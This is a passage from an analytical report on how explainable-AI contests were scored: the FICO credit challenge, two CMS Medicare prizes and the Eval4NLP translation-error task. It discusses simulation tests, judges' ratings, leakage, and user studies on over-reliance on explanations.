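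What readers had to predict is slightly uncertain. *AI Explainability 360* says it was the model's output, which would make this a test of simulatability. The instruction in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* could also mean the real outcome, which is whether the applicant repaid. A reader who applies a 72% accurate model perfectly gets 100% in a test on outputs but only 72% in a test on outcomes. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* objects that an accurate algorithm could pass FICO's test without being interpretable. This objection is strongest if the test was about outcomes, because an "explanation" that only states a good forecast would then do well.

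### Two rules, an interactive application and ten subscales

IBM's entry used the method from *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (Dash, Günlük and Wei, 2018), which searches a huge number of possible rules for a small set and trades accuracy against simplicity. The resulting model had two rules with three conditions each and classed an applicant as good if either rule applied. *TED* (2018), another IBM paper, gives one of the rules: at least 23 satisfactory accounts, an external risk estimate of at least 70 (higher is better), and no more than 63% of the available revolving credit in use. The model was right about 72% of the time, while the best models reached around 74%. The rules can serve as their own explanation, so the explanation is completely faithful to the model, and a reader can check an applicant against them in seconds.

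Second place went to New York University. NYU Tandon's *Summer Undergraduate Research Students Score Big in the FICO Challenge* names the entrants as Oscar Gomez and Steffen Holter, two undergraduates who worked with the computer scientist Enrico Bertini over one summer. They built an interactive application. According to Gomez and Holter's *Fico-Challenge*, the screen for each applicant compared that person's features with everyone else's and highlighted the ones that mattered most to the decision. Where possible, it also suggested changes that would reverse the decision. A second view combined these results for the whole dataset, and users could click through it for more detail.

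The Duke team received a separate prize, the FICO Recognition Award. Its model sorted the 23 features into ten subscales, such as delinquency and length of credit history. Each subscale produced its own probability of default, and the model combined the ten in a weighted sum. Users could type an applicant's details into a website, see the subscales coloured by their contribution, and open any of them to read the calculation. The website also listed the main risk factors and similar past cases. Chen, Lin and colleagues admitted in their first paper on the entry, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), that they may have served FICO's customers more than FICO, since a lender might prefer to keep its model secret.

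People have since described the contest as one in which a single team broke the rules. We Count's abstract for *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI* says that the goal was to build a complicated black box and explain it, and that one team submitted a fully interpretable model instead. The original call asked more broadly for models with both high accuracy and explainability. IBM's entry, a set of rules, was also fully interpretable, so at least two of the three recognised entries had no black box to explain.

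In the 2021 comparison, Duke's model was 73.8% accurate, against 71.1% for IBM's method as the Duke team ran it. The team also reported the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, as 0.806 for its own model and 0.621 for IBM's method. *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*, a set of slides by Duke team member Rudin, repeats the contrast. IBM's AUC looks odd, because the AUC of a model that only answers yes or no is the average of its accuracy on defaulters and on non-defaulters. The two groups were almost equal in size, so an overall accuracy of 71.1% implies an AUC of about 0.7, and the Duke team may have computed 0.621 in some other way. Still, a lender who has to set credit limits can use a ranking by degree of risk, which two yes-or-no rules can't provide.

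### What the clock rewards

FICO had a good reason to measure time. A loan officer with a queue of applications can't study each explanation for ten minutes, and an accurate explanation that nobody finishes is of little use. But someone has to decide how much a second is worth, and the 70:30 weights do not settle this. Suppose the score is

$$S = 0.7\,a + 0.3\left(1 - \frac{t}{L}\right),$$

where $a$ is the share of correct predictions, $t$ is the time per applicant and $L$ is a time limit. This formula and the figures below are invented, since FICO's own conversion is not public.

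| Explanation | Correct | Time | Score with a 3-minute limit | Score with a 30-minute limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short rules | 95% | 20 seconds | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Interactive display | 99% | 100 seconds | 0.83 | 0.98 |

With the same weights, the rules win easily under the short limit and lose under the long one. Under the short limit, the 80 extra seconds lower the score as much as a drop of 19 percentage points in accuracy.

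A timed test puts a display like Duke's at a disadvantage because much of the display's value comes from exploration. A reader can open a subscale, see why a late payment matters, and look up similar applicants. This takes time, and a reader who only has to say "good" or "bad" may not need it. If the test was about real outcomes, Duke's better model gave its readers a small advantage. Its lead of 1.8 percentage points (73.8% versus 72%) would be worth less than eight seconds of reading under the three-minute limit.

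The formula also has a degenerate solution, which is a model that approves everyone. Its explanation needs only two words, and readers will predict its output perfectly and almost instantly. FICO asked for accurate models, which should exclude such an entry, but the score that *AI Explainability 360* describes has no term for the model's own accuracy. An organiser who uses a timed simulation test should therefore set a minimum accuracy first. Even then, the test pushes entrants towards the simplest model that qualifies. This may be good for credit data, since simple models do nearly as well as complex ones. In a field where complex models are much better, the test would reward teams for avoiding the models that most need explaining.

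### Predicting decisions and predicting changes

A model from IBM's later tutorial on the FICO data, published with AI Explainability 360, illustrates what a reader does in such a test. It has the same form as the winning entry but is simpler and less accurate, at 69.7%. It predicts trouble for applicants with more than 17 satisfactory accounts if their external risk estimate is 72 or lower, and for applicants with 17 or fewer if the estimate is 75 or lower.

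One applicant in the data has 29 satisfactory accounts and a risk estimate of 64. In forward simulation, the correct prediction for this applicant is "bad". A counterfactual question might ask what the model would predict if the risk estimate were 74, and the answer would be "good". The two rules are enough to answer both questions. Someone given only a list of important features, showing that the risk estimate and the number of accounts matter most, could probably guess the first answer but would have no way to find the cut-off.

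Counterfactual questions are closer to what a rejected applicant wants to know. Koister made the same point to BigDATAwire about car insurance, where a customer wants to know what would lower the premium. Gomez and Holter built counterfactual answers into their application, but the reported scoring gave no direct credit for them, because readers only had to predict the outputs for the applicants they were shown. Even a correct counterfactual answer describes only the model, and the applicant may have no practical way to raise a risk estimate from 64 to 74.

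Both kinds of test need a control group that makes the same predictions without explanations. FICO's readers were data scientists who knew about credit, so they would expect a model to reject someone with several missed payments even without reading an explanation. If readers predict 80% of decisions correctly with an explanation and 76% without, the explanation added only 4 percentage points. The control matters less for ranking entries if they all explain the same model, because every entry then benefits from the same background knowledge. In the FICO challenge, each team explained its own model. Some models match an expert's expectations more closely than others, and without a separate control for each model, the organisers would attribute that match to the explanation.

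### Experiments with human readers

The best-known experiment on simple and transparent models used apartment prices. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested 3,800 people in a series of experiments, 1,250 of them in the first. They varied whether the model used two features or eight and whether participants could see its formula, but kept its predictions the same. A control group saw no model. For each apartment in the test, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves.

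People who saw the formula with two features were best at guessing the model's predictions. This fits IBM's win, because a forward test should favour a visible model with few parts. But these participants did not follow the model's advice more closely when it would have helped them. When the model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, people who could see the formula were worse at noticing and correcting it, apparently because they had too much information. A bank that chose explanations by forward simulation alone could end up with staff who predict the model's outputs well but overlook its errors.

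Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared five kinds of explanation on two tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and predicting from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. In the forward test, participants studied examples of the model's behaviour and predicted its output for new ones. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions, so each person served as their own control. The researchers balanced the test cases between those the model got right and those it got wrong, so that participants could not do well just by solving the task correctly themselves.

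Most of the explanations made no clear difference. The main exception in the forward test was LIME, which fits a simple formula to a model's behaviour around one input. It raised accuracy on the census data by about 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9. (Koister's team at FICO had tried LIME and found it too imprecise.) An explanation based on similar examples helped in the counterfactual test. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped, which is a problem for any jury that awards marks for how helpful an explanation seems.

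More recent studies have tested explanations from systems that write text, and the results are still mixed. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined whether a language model's explanations help people predict what it would write for a slightly different request. The explanations helped for news summaries but left much more room for improvement for medical suggestions. The researchers suspect that such tests suit tasks that depend on skill better than those that depend on knowledge. An explanation of one medical answer may do little to help people predict what the model would write about another illness.

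*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared a dashboard of explanations with a chat interface. Chat users understood the system better and trusted it more, which supports the Duke and New York teams' belief in interaction. But users of both interfaces relied on the system too much, especially when the chat interface used a language model. As with the apartment prices, better understanding did not lead to better judgement about when to follow the system.

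### Explanations that give away the answer

FICO withheld the predictions from its readers because they were supposed to predict them. An explanation can still give away the prediction, which researchers call leakage. In an example from Hsia and colleagues, explanations use full stops and commas to stand for the predictions.

Ordinary explanations can reveal a model's prediction even when nobody intends to cheat. One of the Duke team's summaries says that the model predicts a high risk for all 700 people with a risk estimate of 63 or less and at least 73% of their revolving credit in use. Suggesting how to reverse a decision also reveals the decision if only rejected applicants get suggestions. An organiser could hide such statements, but would then be testing a damaged version of the entry. Neither FICO's announcement nor the winners' account explains how FICO dealt with this.

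Hase and Bansal avoided the problem in their forward test by using different cases for learning and for prediction, so an explanation couldn't give away the answer. This design measures whether readers have learned something general about the model. An explanation that is useful only for its own case gets no credit, though that is the kind a rejected applicant wants. FICO asked for explanations of individual predictions as well as of the whole model, so this design could have tested only part of each entry.

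Another solution is to keep explanation and test case together and measure the leakage. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed a score for this in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, using trained models in place of human readers. They first check whether a reader who sees only the explanation, without the input, can predict the output. If so, the explanation leaks. They then calculate the gain from explanations separately for the leaking and the non-leaking cases and average the two:

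$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta_{\text{leaking}} + \Delta_{\text{non-leaking}}\right),$$

where each $\Delta$ is the accuracy with input and explanation minus the accuracy with the input alone.

Suppose that explanations leak the answer in 80 of 100 invented cases. They raise accuracy from 70% to 95% in those cases, a gain of 25 points, but lower it from 60% to 55% in the other 20. The plain average is a gain of 19 points, and the adjusted score is 10. The adjustment roughly halves the reward for leaking, but the score remains positive even though these explanations help only when they give the answer away. Publishing both gains and requiring a positive gain on the non-leaking cases would be safer. This needs enough non-leaking cases to measure the gain, and 20 are far too few.

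### The readers and the bill

FICO chose readers who resembled its own staff. Data scientists' understanding matters because they have to approve a credit model before a bank uses it, but unlike most applicants, they already know what "net fraction revolving burden" means. IBM's tutorial gives data scientists rules, loan officers similar past applicants, and customers a list of the facts that would have changed the result. IBM's winning entry gives the kind of explanation meant for data scientists. If FICO had recruited applicants and asked them what they could do to get the loan, the New York entry might well have beaten it.

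Expert readers are also scarce, which limits the size of the test. Suppose readers predict 70% of decisions correctly without an explanation and an organiser wants to detect an improvement to 75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the organiser needs about 1,250 independent answers with the explanation and as many without. A 10-point improvement would need only about 290 answers in each group, but a 2-point improvement, which could easily be the difference between two good entries, would need about 8,000.

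Answers from one person are not independent, because some readers are better than others. If each reader gives $m$ answers and the correlation between answers by the same reader is $r$, the organiser has to multiply the number of answers by

$$1 + (m - 1)\,r.$$

With 30 answers per reader and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 2.45, which raises the 1,250 answers to about 3,060, from 102 readers. At one minute per answer, one entry would take 51 hours. Ten entries and one shared control group would take about 560 hours, and ten entries with different models and separate control groups would take more than 1,000.

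An organiser can reduce this expense by having the same people judge several entries, since differences between readers then largely cancel out. But readers learn about the data as they go, which favours the entries they see later, so the order has to vary at random from reader to reader. The time limit makes random ordering more important, because practice also makes people faster. Crowd workers are much cheaper than data scientists, which is how the apartment study could afford thousands of participants, but they suit only tasks that need no expert knowledge. Some researchers now use language models as readers to avoid the expense altogether.

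## Clinicians and weighted criteria in two Medicare prizes

In 2019 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs public health insurance for older people, opened a $1.65 million contest to predict which patients would soon need hospital care. CMS partnered with the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP), a professional association, which recruited doctors to judge how well the entrants explained their predictions. Unlike the executives on the ACPR's jury, these judges belonged to the profession that would use the explanations.

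### Predictions from insurance claims

Entrants in the AI Health Outcomes Challenge worked with claims, the bills that hospitals and doctors send to Medicare. CMS gave them claims for a random 5% of patients, or 2.5 to 3 million people. They had to predict who would have an unplanned admission to a hospital or nursing facility within 30 days, and who would suffer an adverse event such as an infection caught in hospital. In the final round they also had to predict who would die within 12 months. CMS could compute accuracy because later claims showed what happened to each patient.

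The official rules, CMS's *Announcement of Requirements and Registration for "Artificial Intelligence Health Outcomes Challenge"* (2020), also asked for ways to explain the predictions to front-line clinicians and patients. CMS (2019) said in a fact sheet that it wanted this because explainable systems would help clinicians "understand and trust" the AI's output. Understanding and trust are different goals, and an organiser can test understanding with questions that have right answers, but more trust is an improvement only if the predictions are reliable.

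The rules warn that many claims reach Medicare's system only weeks or months after the 30-day window has closed. In real use, a display could therefore explain a patient's risk clearly and persuasively while leaving out the patient's most recent illness, and a doctor looking at it would have no way to notice the omission.

### Three rounds of judging

For the first round, more than 300 applicants each submitted a form and at most ten slides. Data scientists, health-data specialists and clinicians evaluated the applications, according to CMS (2019), and a CMS panel then chose 25. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Health Outcomes Challenge* lists IBM, the Mayo Clinic and Columbia University among the 25.

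CMS published a rubric for this round in its slides for applicants, *Artificial Intelligence Health Outcomes Challenge*. The proposal's impact counted for 30% of the score, its innovation for 30% and "Human-AI Collaboration" for 40%. Under the last heading, judges had to answer how the tool would work with clinicians and patients, how it would benefit people on Medicare, and what the team would do to explain predictions "to build trust and drive transparency". Only the third question is about explanations, so if judges weighted the three equally, explanations made up about 13% of the score.

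In the second round, the 25 teams built their systems and wrote papers about them. Under the rules, a neutral third party would compare each system's performance with a CMS baseline, and an analysis of explainability would give insight into how the system used its data. This second criterion is about the model, so it comes close to faithfulness. But when CMS (2020) announced the seven finalists, it described the criterion as how well entrants "visually demonstrated how clinicians could use their model forecasts" to improve care. Clinicians from the AAFP reviewed these displays. A family doctor is well placed to judge whether a display would be useful in a consultation, but can't tell from it whether the reasons it lists are the ones that influenced the model.

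The final round followed the same pattern. Fowler and Gerber (2021), in *Lessons Learned from the CMS Artificial Intelligence Health Outcomes Challenge*, name three of the accuracy measures. The first was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which the Duke team also reported for its credit model. The second was calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk of admission are admitted. The third was precision, the share of flagged patients who later have the predicted event. AAFP clinicians scored explainability, and a panel of senior CMS officials reviewed the submissions and picked the winners. On 30 April 2021 CMS gave the first prize of up to $1 million to ClosedLoop.ai, a health-data company in Texas, and up to $230,000 to the runner-up, Geisinger, a hospital system in Pennsylvania.

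CMS (2021) wrote that these two stood out for consistently strong performance on every element "while generating the best prediction accuracy results". A final scored on accuracy alone would probably have produced the same top two, though perhaps in the other order. The explainability scores may still have mattered, because the displays had helped decide which seven teams reached the final. But CMS never said who had the best explainability score, so outsiders can't tell whether any team lost because of a poor explanation. ClosedLoop announced that it had gone beyond AI that clinicians trust and had "built a product that clinicians love". Although this is advertising, how much clinicians like a product is close to what a panel of doctors looking at displays can measure.

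### The 40% weight

The AAFP put the clinicians' share of the score higher than the rubric suggests. In *CMS Names Winners of AI Health Outcomes Challenge* (Borgmeyer, 2021), Steven Waldren, the academy's chief medical informatics officer, said that family physicians served as judges in both stages of evaluation, assessing clinical merit and usability. He said 40% of the scoring concerned how the AI solution "interfaced with clinicians".

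Waldren did not specify the round, but his 40% matches the weight for human-AI collaboration in the first, where the judges saw only forms and slides. CMS's notice gives no weights for the second round and leaves the details of the third for later. The later rounds may have used the same 40%, and CMS may have told the entrants so. If Waldren meant only the first round, nobody outside the contest knows how much the doctors' opinions counted once there were real predictions to explain. "Interfaced with clinicians" also covers more than explainability, so a system that fits neatly into a doctor's working day could score well on it with hardly any explanation.

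### The fraud contest of 2025

CMS made explainability a separate criterion in a later contest, the Crushing Fraud Chili Cook-Off, which opened in August 2025 and sought explainable machine learning that finds suspicious patterns in Medicare claims. CMS received 259 proposals within a month, and a third-party panel of experts scored them. The final report, *Crushing Fraud Chili Cook-Off Competition* (2026), lists five criteria, each worth 20% of the score. One was "Explainability and Interpretability". The others were relevance and likely impact, originality and technical quality, feasibility, and clarity of writing.

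Under equal weights, a team can make up for a weak explanation method with good writing. Judges may also find it hard to tell the two apart, since a well-written proposal makes any method sound easier to understand. ChaLearn's jury had the same difficulty with its separate marks for clarity and explainability.

Ten teams advanced to the second phase. According to CMS's contest web page, *Crushing Fraud Chili Cook-Off Competition*, they got access to real claims on 30 October and had only until 1 December to submit their findings. On 15 December CMS named Milliman, an actuarial firm, as the winner.

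Fraud investigators need explanations for a different purpose from doctors, which is to judge whether unusual billing is fraudulent. A computer can find a clinic that bills far more than its neighbours, but the clinic may treat sicker people. Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS launches 'chili cook-off' AI competition to tackle Medicare fraud* reports CMS's view that detecting a pattern is not enough to establish fraud, and that people have to understand the reasons for it. Trust was again one of the aims, as CMS added that explainable AI "enhances trust in the system".

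### What entrants offered as explanations

CMS counted the explanation methods in all 259 proposals and found that rules were the most common, appearing in 53%. Half used LIME or SHAP. LIME is one of the methods that Hase and Bansal tested, and SHAP divides a model's output among the input features according to how much each contributes. Graphs or networks, which can show, for example, that two suppliers share an unusual number of patients, appeared in 49%. These figures add up to 152%, which means that many teams combined methods.

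The three kinds of method explain different things. A rule shows the condition that triggered an alert. SHAP and LIME estimate which facts about a provider raised its score, and a network shows whom the provider deals with. One mark for explainability has to cover all three, so the panel faced Doshi-Velez and Kim's problem of comparing explanations that have no common unit. A human judge can still give each of them a mark, but CMS did not publish guidance on what deserves a high one. The percentages also do not show which methods work, because the report does not relate them to the scores.

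Several finalists used large language models to explain results in ordinary words. Cormac, which had also been among the 25 in the earlier prize, produced a short explanation "in human language" with a score. MindPetal gave part of its network data to an AI agent, asked it to act as a Medicare investigator, and told it to show its work. The team reported that the agent's findings agreed with the team's earlier analysis and added new leads. The agreement is weak support for the agent's findings because both analyses used the same data. When a second model writes the explanation, its reasons may also be fluent but unrelated to the first model's decision, a worry Jacovi and Goldberg had raised.

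Milliman took a more conservative approach, giving each provider a risk score made up of separate components. It supplied an "Evidence Package" with data on each component, so an investigator could see what had driven the score. CMS praised the approach as rigorous and transparent. If the score is calculated from those components, the explanation is necessarily faithful to how it was calculated.

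But a faithful account of the score can't show that a provider has committed fraud. Milliman found that the most anomalous 0.5% of providers had received $870 million in the 5% sample, and multiplied this by 20 to estimate $17.4 billion of "potential financial exposure" for the whole programme. That figure estimates what Medicare paid to unusual providers, including an unknown amount for legitimate care. Milliman also noted that its model, using claims alone, had flagged providers under investigation by the Department of Justice. This is better evidence, but Milliman does not state in its summary how many such providers there were, how many the model missed, or how many of the others it flagged were innocent. In the earlier prize, CMS could check predictions against what later happened to the patients. A fraud contest has no comparable set of correct answers unless the organisers compile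 one from closed cases.

### Weights for plans, none for products

| Round | What the judges assessed | Weights CMS published |
|---|---|---|
| Health outcomes, first round (2019) | A form and up to ten slides | Impact 30%, innovation 30%, human-AI collaboration 40% |
| Health outcomes, second round (2020) | Working systems, papers and visual displays | None |
| Health outcomes, final (2021) | Refined systems, displays and work on bias | None |
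| Fraud, first phase (2025) | Written proposals | Five criteria at 20% each |
| Fraud, final (2025) | Findings from real claims | None |

In both contests, the published weights apply to the proposal round, when the explanations did not exist yet. Judges can assess from a proposal whether a plan to use SHAP values and a dashboard is sensible, but they have to wait until the later rounds to assess whether a doctor or investigator will understand the result. For those rounds, CMS disclosed who judged and, in general terms, what they looked at.

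CMS's notices and reports on the two contests contain no rating scale for explainability, no scores for any entry and no figure for agreement between the judges. Under the 2020 rules, entrants had no right to learn one another's results. Companies may not want to enter a contest that publishes their failures, but CMS could have reported how closely the doctors agreed without naming any team. It could also have published the two winners' marks, which would have shown later entrants what family physicians regard as a good explanation.

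### Liked explanations and correct decisions

Even if the doctors agreed perfectly, their scores would matter only if people make better decisions with explanations they like. Two experiments published in 2020, while the first prize was under way, give reasons to doubt that they do.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, showed people photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI gave a recommendation, which was wrong for a quarter of the meals. Its explanations either listed the ingredients it had recognised or showed four meals it had identified as similar and left people to draw their own conclusion. Each of the 65 participants who got explanations saw both kinds.

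Most participants preferred the ingredient lists (63%), trusted them more (65%) and found them more helpful (68%). When the AI was right, the two kinds of explanation led to similar results. But when it was wrong, people answered correctly only 48% of the time with the ingredient lists, compared with 63% with the similar meals.

An organiser who looked only at average accuracy would have missed this. If the AI is right in a share $a$ of cases, and people answer correctly at a rate $c$ when it is right and $w$ when it is wrong, then their overall accuracy is

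$$a\,c + (1-a)\,w.$$

With $a = 0.75$, the similar meals give 0.75 × 0.78 + 0.25 × 0.63, or about 74%, and the ingredient lists give 0.75 × 0.81 + 0.25 × 0.48, or about 73%. The 15-point gap on the errors becomes an overall gap of less than two points. If the same rates held for an AI that was right 95% of the time, the ingredient lists would win by 79% to 77%. (They might not hold, because people behave differently when errors are rare, and the three-point difference on correct recommendations could be due to chance.) An organiser can therefore change the winner by changing the number of errors in the test, and should report the two rates separately. For a doctor, the rate on errors may matter more if a missed error means a patient goes without help.

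Explanations of either kind raised accuracy in this experiment, from 68% with recommendations alone to 74%. The evidence is therefore against choosing between explanations by asking people which they prefer, not against providing them.

In a companion experiment, 183 other people had to predict the AI's decisions, as in the FICO contest's reading test, rather than judge the meals themselves. The preference reversed, with 62% favouring the similar meals. Eight of 11 people who did the original task while thinking aloud also preferred the similar meals. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people judge explanations differently when something forces them to pay close attention. A physician on a prize panel has to study each display to mark it, but in a busy clinic she may only glance at it while thinking about the patient, so her mark could be a poor guide even to her own later preference.

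### Explanations compared with a confidence score

Gagan Bansal, Wu and colleagues ran a larger test in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). (He is not the Bansal who worked with Hase on the study of film reviews.) They began with a problem in earlier studies that had found explanations helpful. In every one they checked, the AI alone did better than people working with it. For predictions of dangerously low blood oxygen, for instance, people alone had an AUC of 0.66, people with an explained AI had 0.78, and the AI alone had 0.81. When the AI is that much better than people, any display that makes them agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even if it misleads them.

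Bansal and colleagues matched the AI's accuracy to that of people working alone. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school entrance exam. The AI judged 84% of the reviews correctly and answered 65% of the exam questions correctly. Workers earned an extra bonus on the reviews only if they got more than 90% right, so copying the AI was not enough. The comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. Other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, LIME identified the influential words, which makes the result relevant to the half of the fraud proposals that relied on SHAP or LIME.

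On the beer reviews, people working alone were 82% accurate. When they saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, they reached 89%, better than either the people or the AI alone. Adding highlighted words gave 88%, which was not a significant change, and explanations didn't significantly help on the other two tasks either. Explanations tended to make people accept the recommendation whether or not it was correct, so the gains on correct advice and losses on wrong advice roughly cancelled out. The book reviews were a partial exception, since highlights helped by about 5% there even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues think the AI's mistakes there were so obvious that people had learned to ignore it.

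Their survey resembles what a jury does. For some groups, one of the researchers chose the most convincing phrases by hand instead of using LIME. Among people who judged beer reviews, 53% found these expert explanations useful, against 38% for the automatic ones, and for book reviews the figures were 50% and 40%. The researchers had not planned to compare these ratings and did not test the differences for significance. A prize based on users' ratings would have gone to the expert explanations, although they did not significantly improve accuracy in either case.

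Neither experiment involved doctors, and Bansal and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to experts who make medical diagnoses. A physician knows things about a patient that are not in the claims and might use an explanation to spot what the model has missed. Medical experts did this in Lipton's pneumonia example, where they could see the whole model and recognised that its link between asthma and lower risk made no sense. But they were inspecting the model's general patterns before anyone used it, which is a different task from glancing at one patient's risk factors. CMS could also have asked its physicians to look for medically absurd patterns in each finalist's model.

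Both experiments also predate the current language models, which write far more convincing explanations than a list of ingredients. The limited newer evidence does not suggest that fluency solves the problem. The chat users in He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju's 2025 study, for example, trusted the system more but still relied on it too much. An older result that Buçinca and colleagues cite is more worrying for juries. Participants trusted a biased model almost ten times more when a misleading explanation hid its bias than when a truthful one revealed it.

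### The case for scoring acceptance

A reasonable reply to all this is that a tool clinicians will not use has no effect on anyone's health, however well it performs in an experiment. CMS listed greater use of AI feedback among the contest's objectives, and its rules describe physicians as sometimes overwhelmed by the reports and alerts they already receive. Buçinca and colleagues, who are critical of trust ratings, grant that trust and preference may predict whether people intend to attend to an AI at all. On this view, the family physicians were right to consider whether colleagues like them would use such a tool.

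Suppose doctors open one display for 60 of every 100 patients, and it improves one decision in 20. They open a second display for only 20 patients, but it improves one decision in ten. The first improves three decisions and the second two, so the organiser should prefer the first even though it helps less each time it is opened. But if the first display instead made one decision in 20 worse, opening it for 60 patients rather than 20 would lead to three worse decisions rather than one. Acceptance multiplies an explanation's effect, good or bad, so it is worth scoring only alongside a measure of that effect. A sensible rule would be to require a minimum mark from clinicians and then rank the entries that pass by the quality of the decisions people make with them.

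A panel's opinion is also an indirect measure of acceptance. During a trial, an organiser can count how often doctors open a display and how often they change their plans afterwards. Bansal's participants adjusted their use of the AI. Of those who judged book reviews, where the AI added little, 30% said they had mostly ignored it, against 11% for the exam questions. But they learned after every answer whether they had been right, whereas a doctor who sends a nurse to visit one patient and not another may wait weeks to find out what happened, and often never does.

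CMS had most of what it needed to measure how the finalists' displays affected physicians' decisions, because the claims recorded each patient's later admissions. It could have given physicians a set of past patients, including some for whom the model had been confidently wrong, and asked them to allocate a limited number of home visits. One group would have seen only the risk scores and another the full displays. Comparing the groups would have shown whether the displays helped physicians pick out the patients who were later admitted, but not whether a visit would have kept those patients out of hospital, since old claims only record the care people received.

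## Highlighted words scored against people and against the model

LIME and SHAP, which half of the proposals in Medicare's fraud contest relied on, can also explain a model's decision about a text. They give each word a number for how much it mattered to the decision, and a display can highlight the words with the highest numbers. Many other methods produce the same kind of output, so a program can score thousands of these explanations without a jury. It can compare the highlighted words with words that people marked, or delete the highlighted words and check how the model's decision changes.

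### Translation errors in the Eval4NLP shared task

*The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation* (Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest that compared entries' word scores with errors that people had marked. Each entry received a sentence and a machine translation of it, and had to estimate the translation's quality without seeing a correct version. It also had to score every word, giving the highest scores to the words that explained a low estimate. The organisers reasoned that marked errors could serve as the answer key because errors are the natural explanation for a low estimate.

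The answer key covers 4,590 translations in four language pairs. Up to four bilingual annotators rated each translation and, unless they thought it was perfect, highlighted the words that justified their rating. A word entered the key if most of them highlighted it. The work cost about 4,000 euros, far less than a reading test with experts. Agreement between annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.42 to 0.67, so the key is somewhat uncertain.

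One Romanian sentence describes Serbian troops pursuing the retreating Austrians. A machine translated it as "Serbian troops started pursuing Austria on 20 August in withdrawal." All three annotators highlighted "withdrawal", two highlighted "Austria" and "in", and one highlighted the date. The key therefore contains only "Austria", "in" and "withdrawal".

Suppose an entry ranks "withdrawal" first, then "Austria", "August" and "in" (an invented ranking). The contest used three measures:

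- Recall at top-K takes as many of the top-ranked words as the key contains. Here two of the top three are in the key, which gives 0.67.
- The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen marked word outranks a randomly chosen unmarked one. With the full stop, there are 3 × 8 = 24 such pairs, and only "August" and "in" are in the wrong order, which gives 23/24, or 0.96.
- Average precision goes down the ranking and notes, at each marked word, what share of the words so far are marked. The shares are 1, 1 and 3/4, which average 0.92.

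The organisers averaged each measure over all the imperfect translations, ranked the teams on each, and averaged the ranks.

Six teams took part. One of the two tracks barred teams from training on marked words, because the organisers hoped to encourage methods that do not need expensive word-by-word marking. NICT-Kyoto, a team from a Japanese research institute, entered that track and won the contest, coming first in three of the four language pairs. The team made its own marks by running translation software on texts that already had human translations, comparing the two versions, and labelling the words that did not match as errors. It then trained one network to predict both the quality of the sentence and these labels. The word scores came from the network's attention weights, which control how much each word contributes at a given step of the computation.

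The table gives the AUC for words in the translation. It also gives the correlation between each entry's quality estimates and people's ratings.

| Entry | Russian–German, words | Russian–German, ratings | German–Chinese, words | German–Chinese, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICT-Kyoto | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| IST-Unbabel, no word labels | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| CLIP-UMD | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
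| Organisers' model with LIME | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | −0.02 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

On German–Chinese, NICT-Kyoto found the errors much better than any other entrant, but its quality estimates were only middling. One would expect better estimates if they had been based on the highlighted errors. The network may have learned to find errors and to rate sentences separately. However, most of the German–Chinese translations were good, which makes it harder for any system's estimates to correlate with the ratings. Fomicheva and colleagues found that, across the contest, good quality estimates did not go together with good word scores.

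LIME did worse than random scores on Russian–German. It may have misdescribed the organisers' model, or it may have correctly shown that the model relied on words other than the errors. Overlap with people's marks cannot show which is true.

The organisers openly listed plausibility as their first aim. They also hoped to learn how far the systems' reasoning resembled human reasoning, but overlap between the systems' highlights and people's can show this only if the systems' highlights are already known to be faithful. The contest did measure the ability to find translation errors well, and that ability is useful to a translator whether or not it explains anything about the model. However, nobody can highlight a word that the translation has left out. Russian has no articles, for example, so a system translating from Russian into German may omit an article that the German needs.

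### When the model has other reasons

Jacovi and Goldberg object to human answer keys because a model may rely on different evidence than people do. Their objection applies to any score based on overlap with the words people highlighted. For example, a model might correctly classify a film review as positive because it has learned that the director's films get good reviews. If the annotators marked "moving" and "brilliant", a method that correctly highlights the director's name would score zero.

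*QUACKIE* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020) points out a further problem with comparing entries that use different models. When a model's prediction is wrong, its reasons probably differ from those of the annotators, who had the right answer in mind. A more accurate model therefore tends to score better on its explanations. The organiser could leave out the wrong predictions, but then each model would be scored on a different set of texts.

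Their benchmark includes two fixed models and an answer key that required no human annotation. It pairs passages with questions, and the model has to say whether the passage contains an answer. If it does, the sentence with the answer should be the most important one. Simple gradients, which measure how strongly the output reacts to tiny changes in a word's numerical representation, picked out that sentence in 91% of cases for one model and 75% for the other. LIME did so in 70% and 58% of cases, and random choice in about 25%. But LIME works by testing many altered copies of a text, and Rychener and colleagues could run only 100 copies instead of the default 5,000, which they estimated would take close to 200 days.

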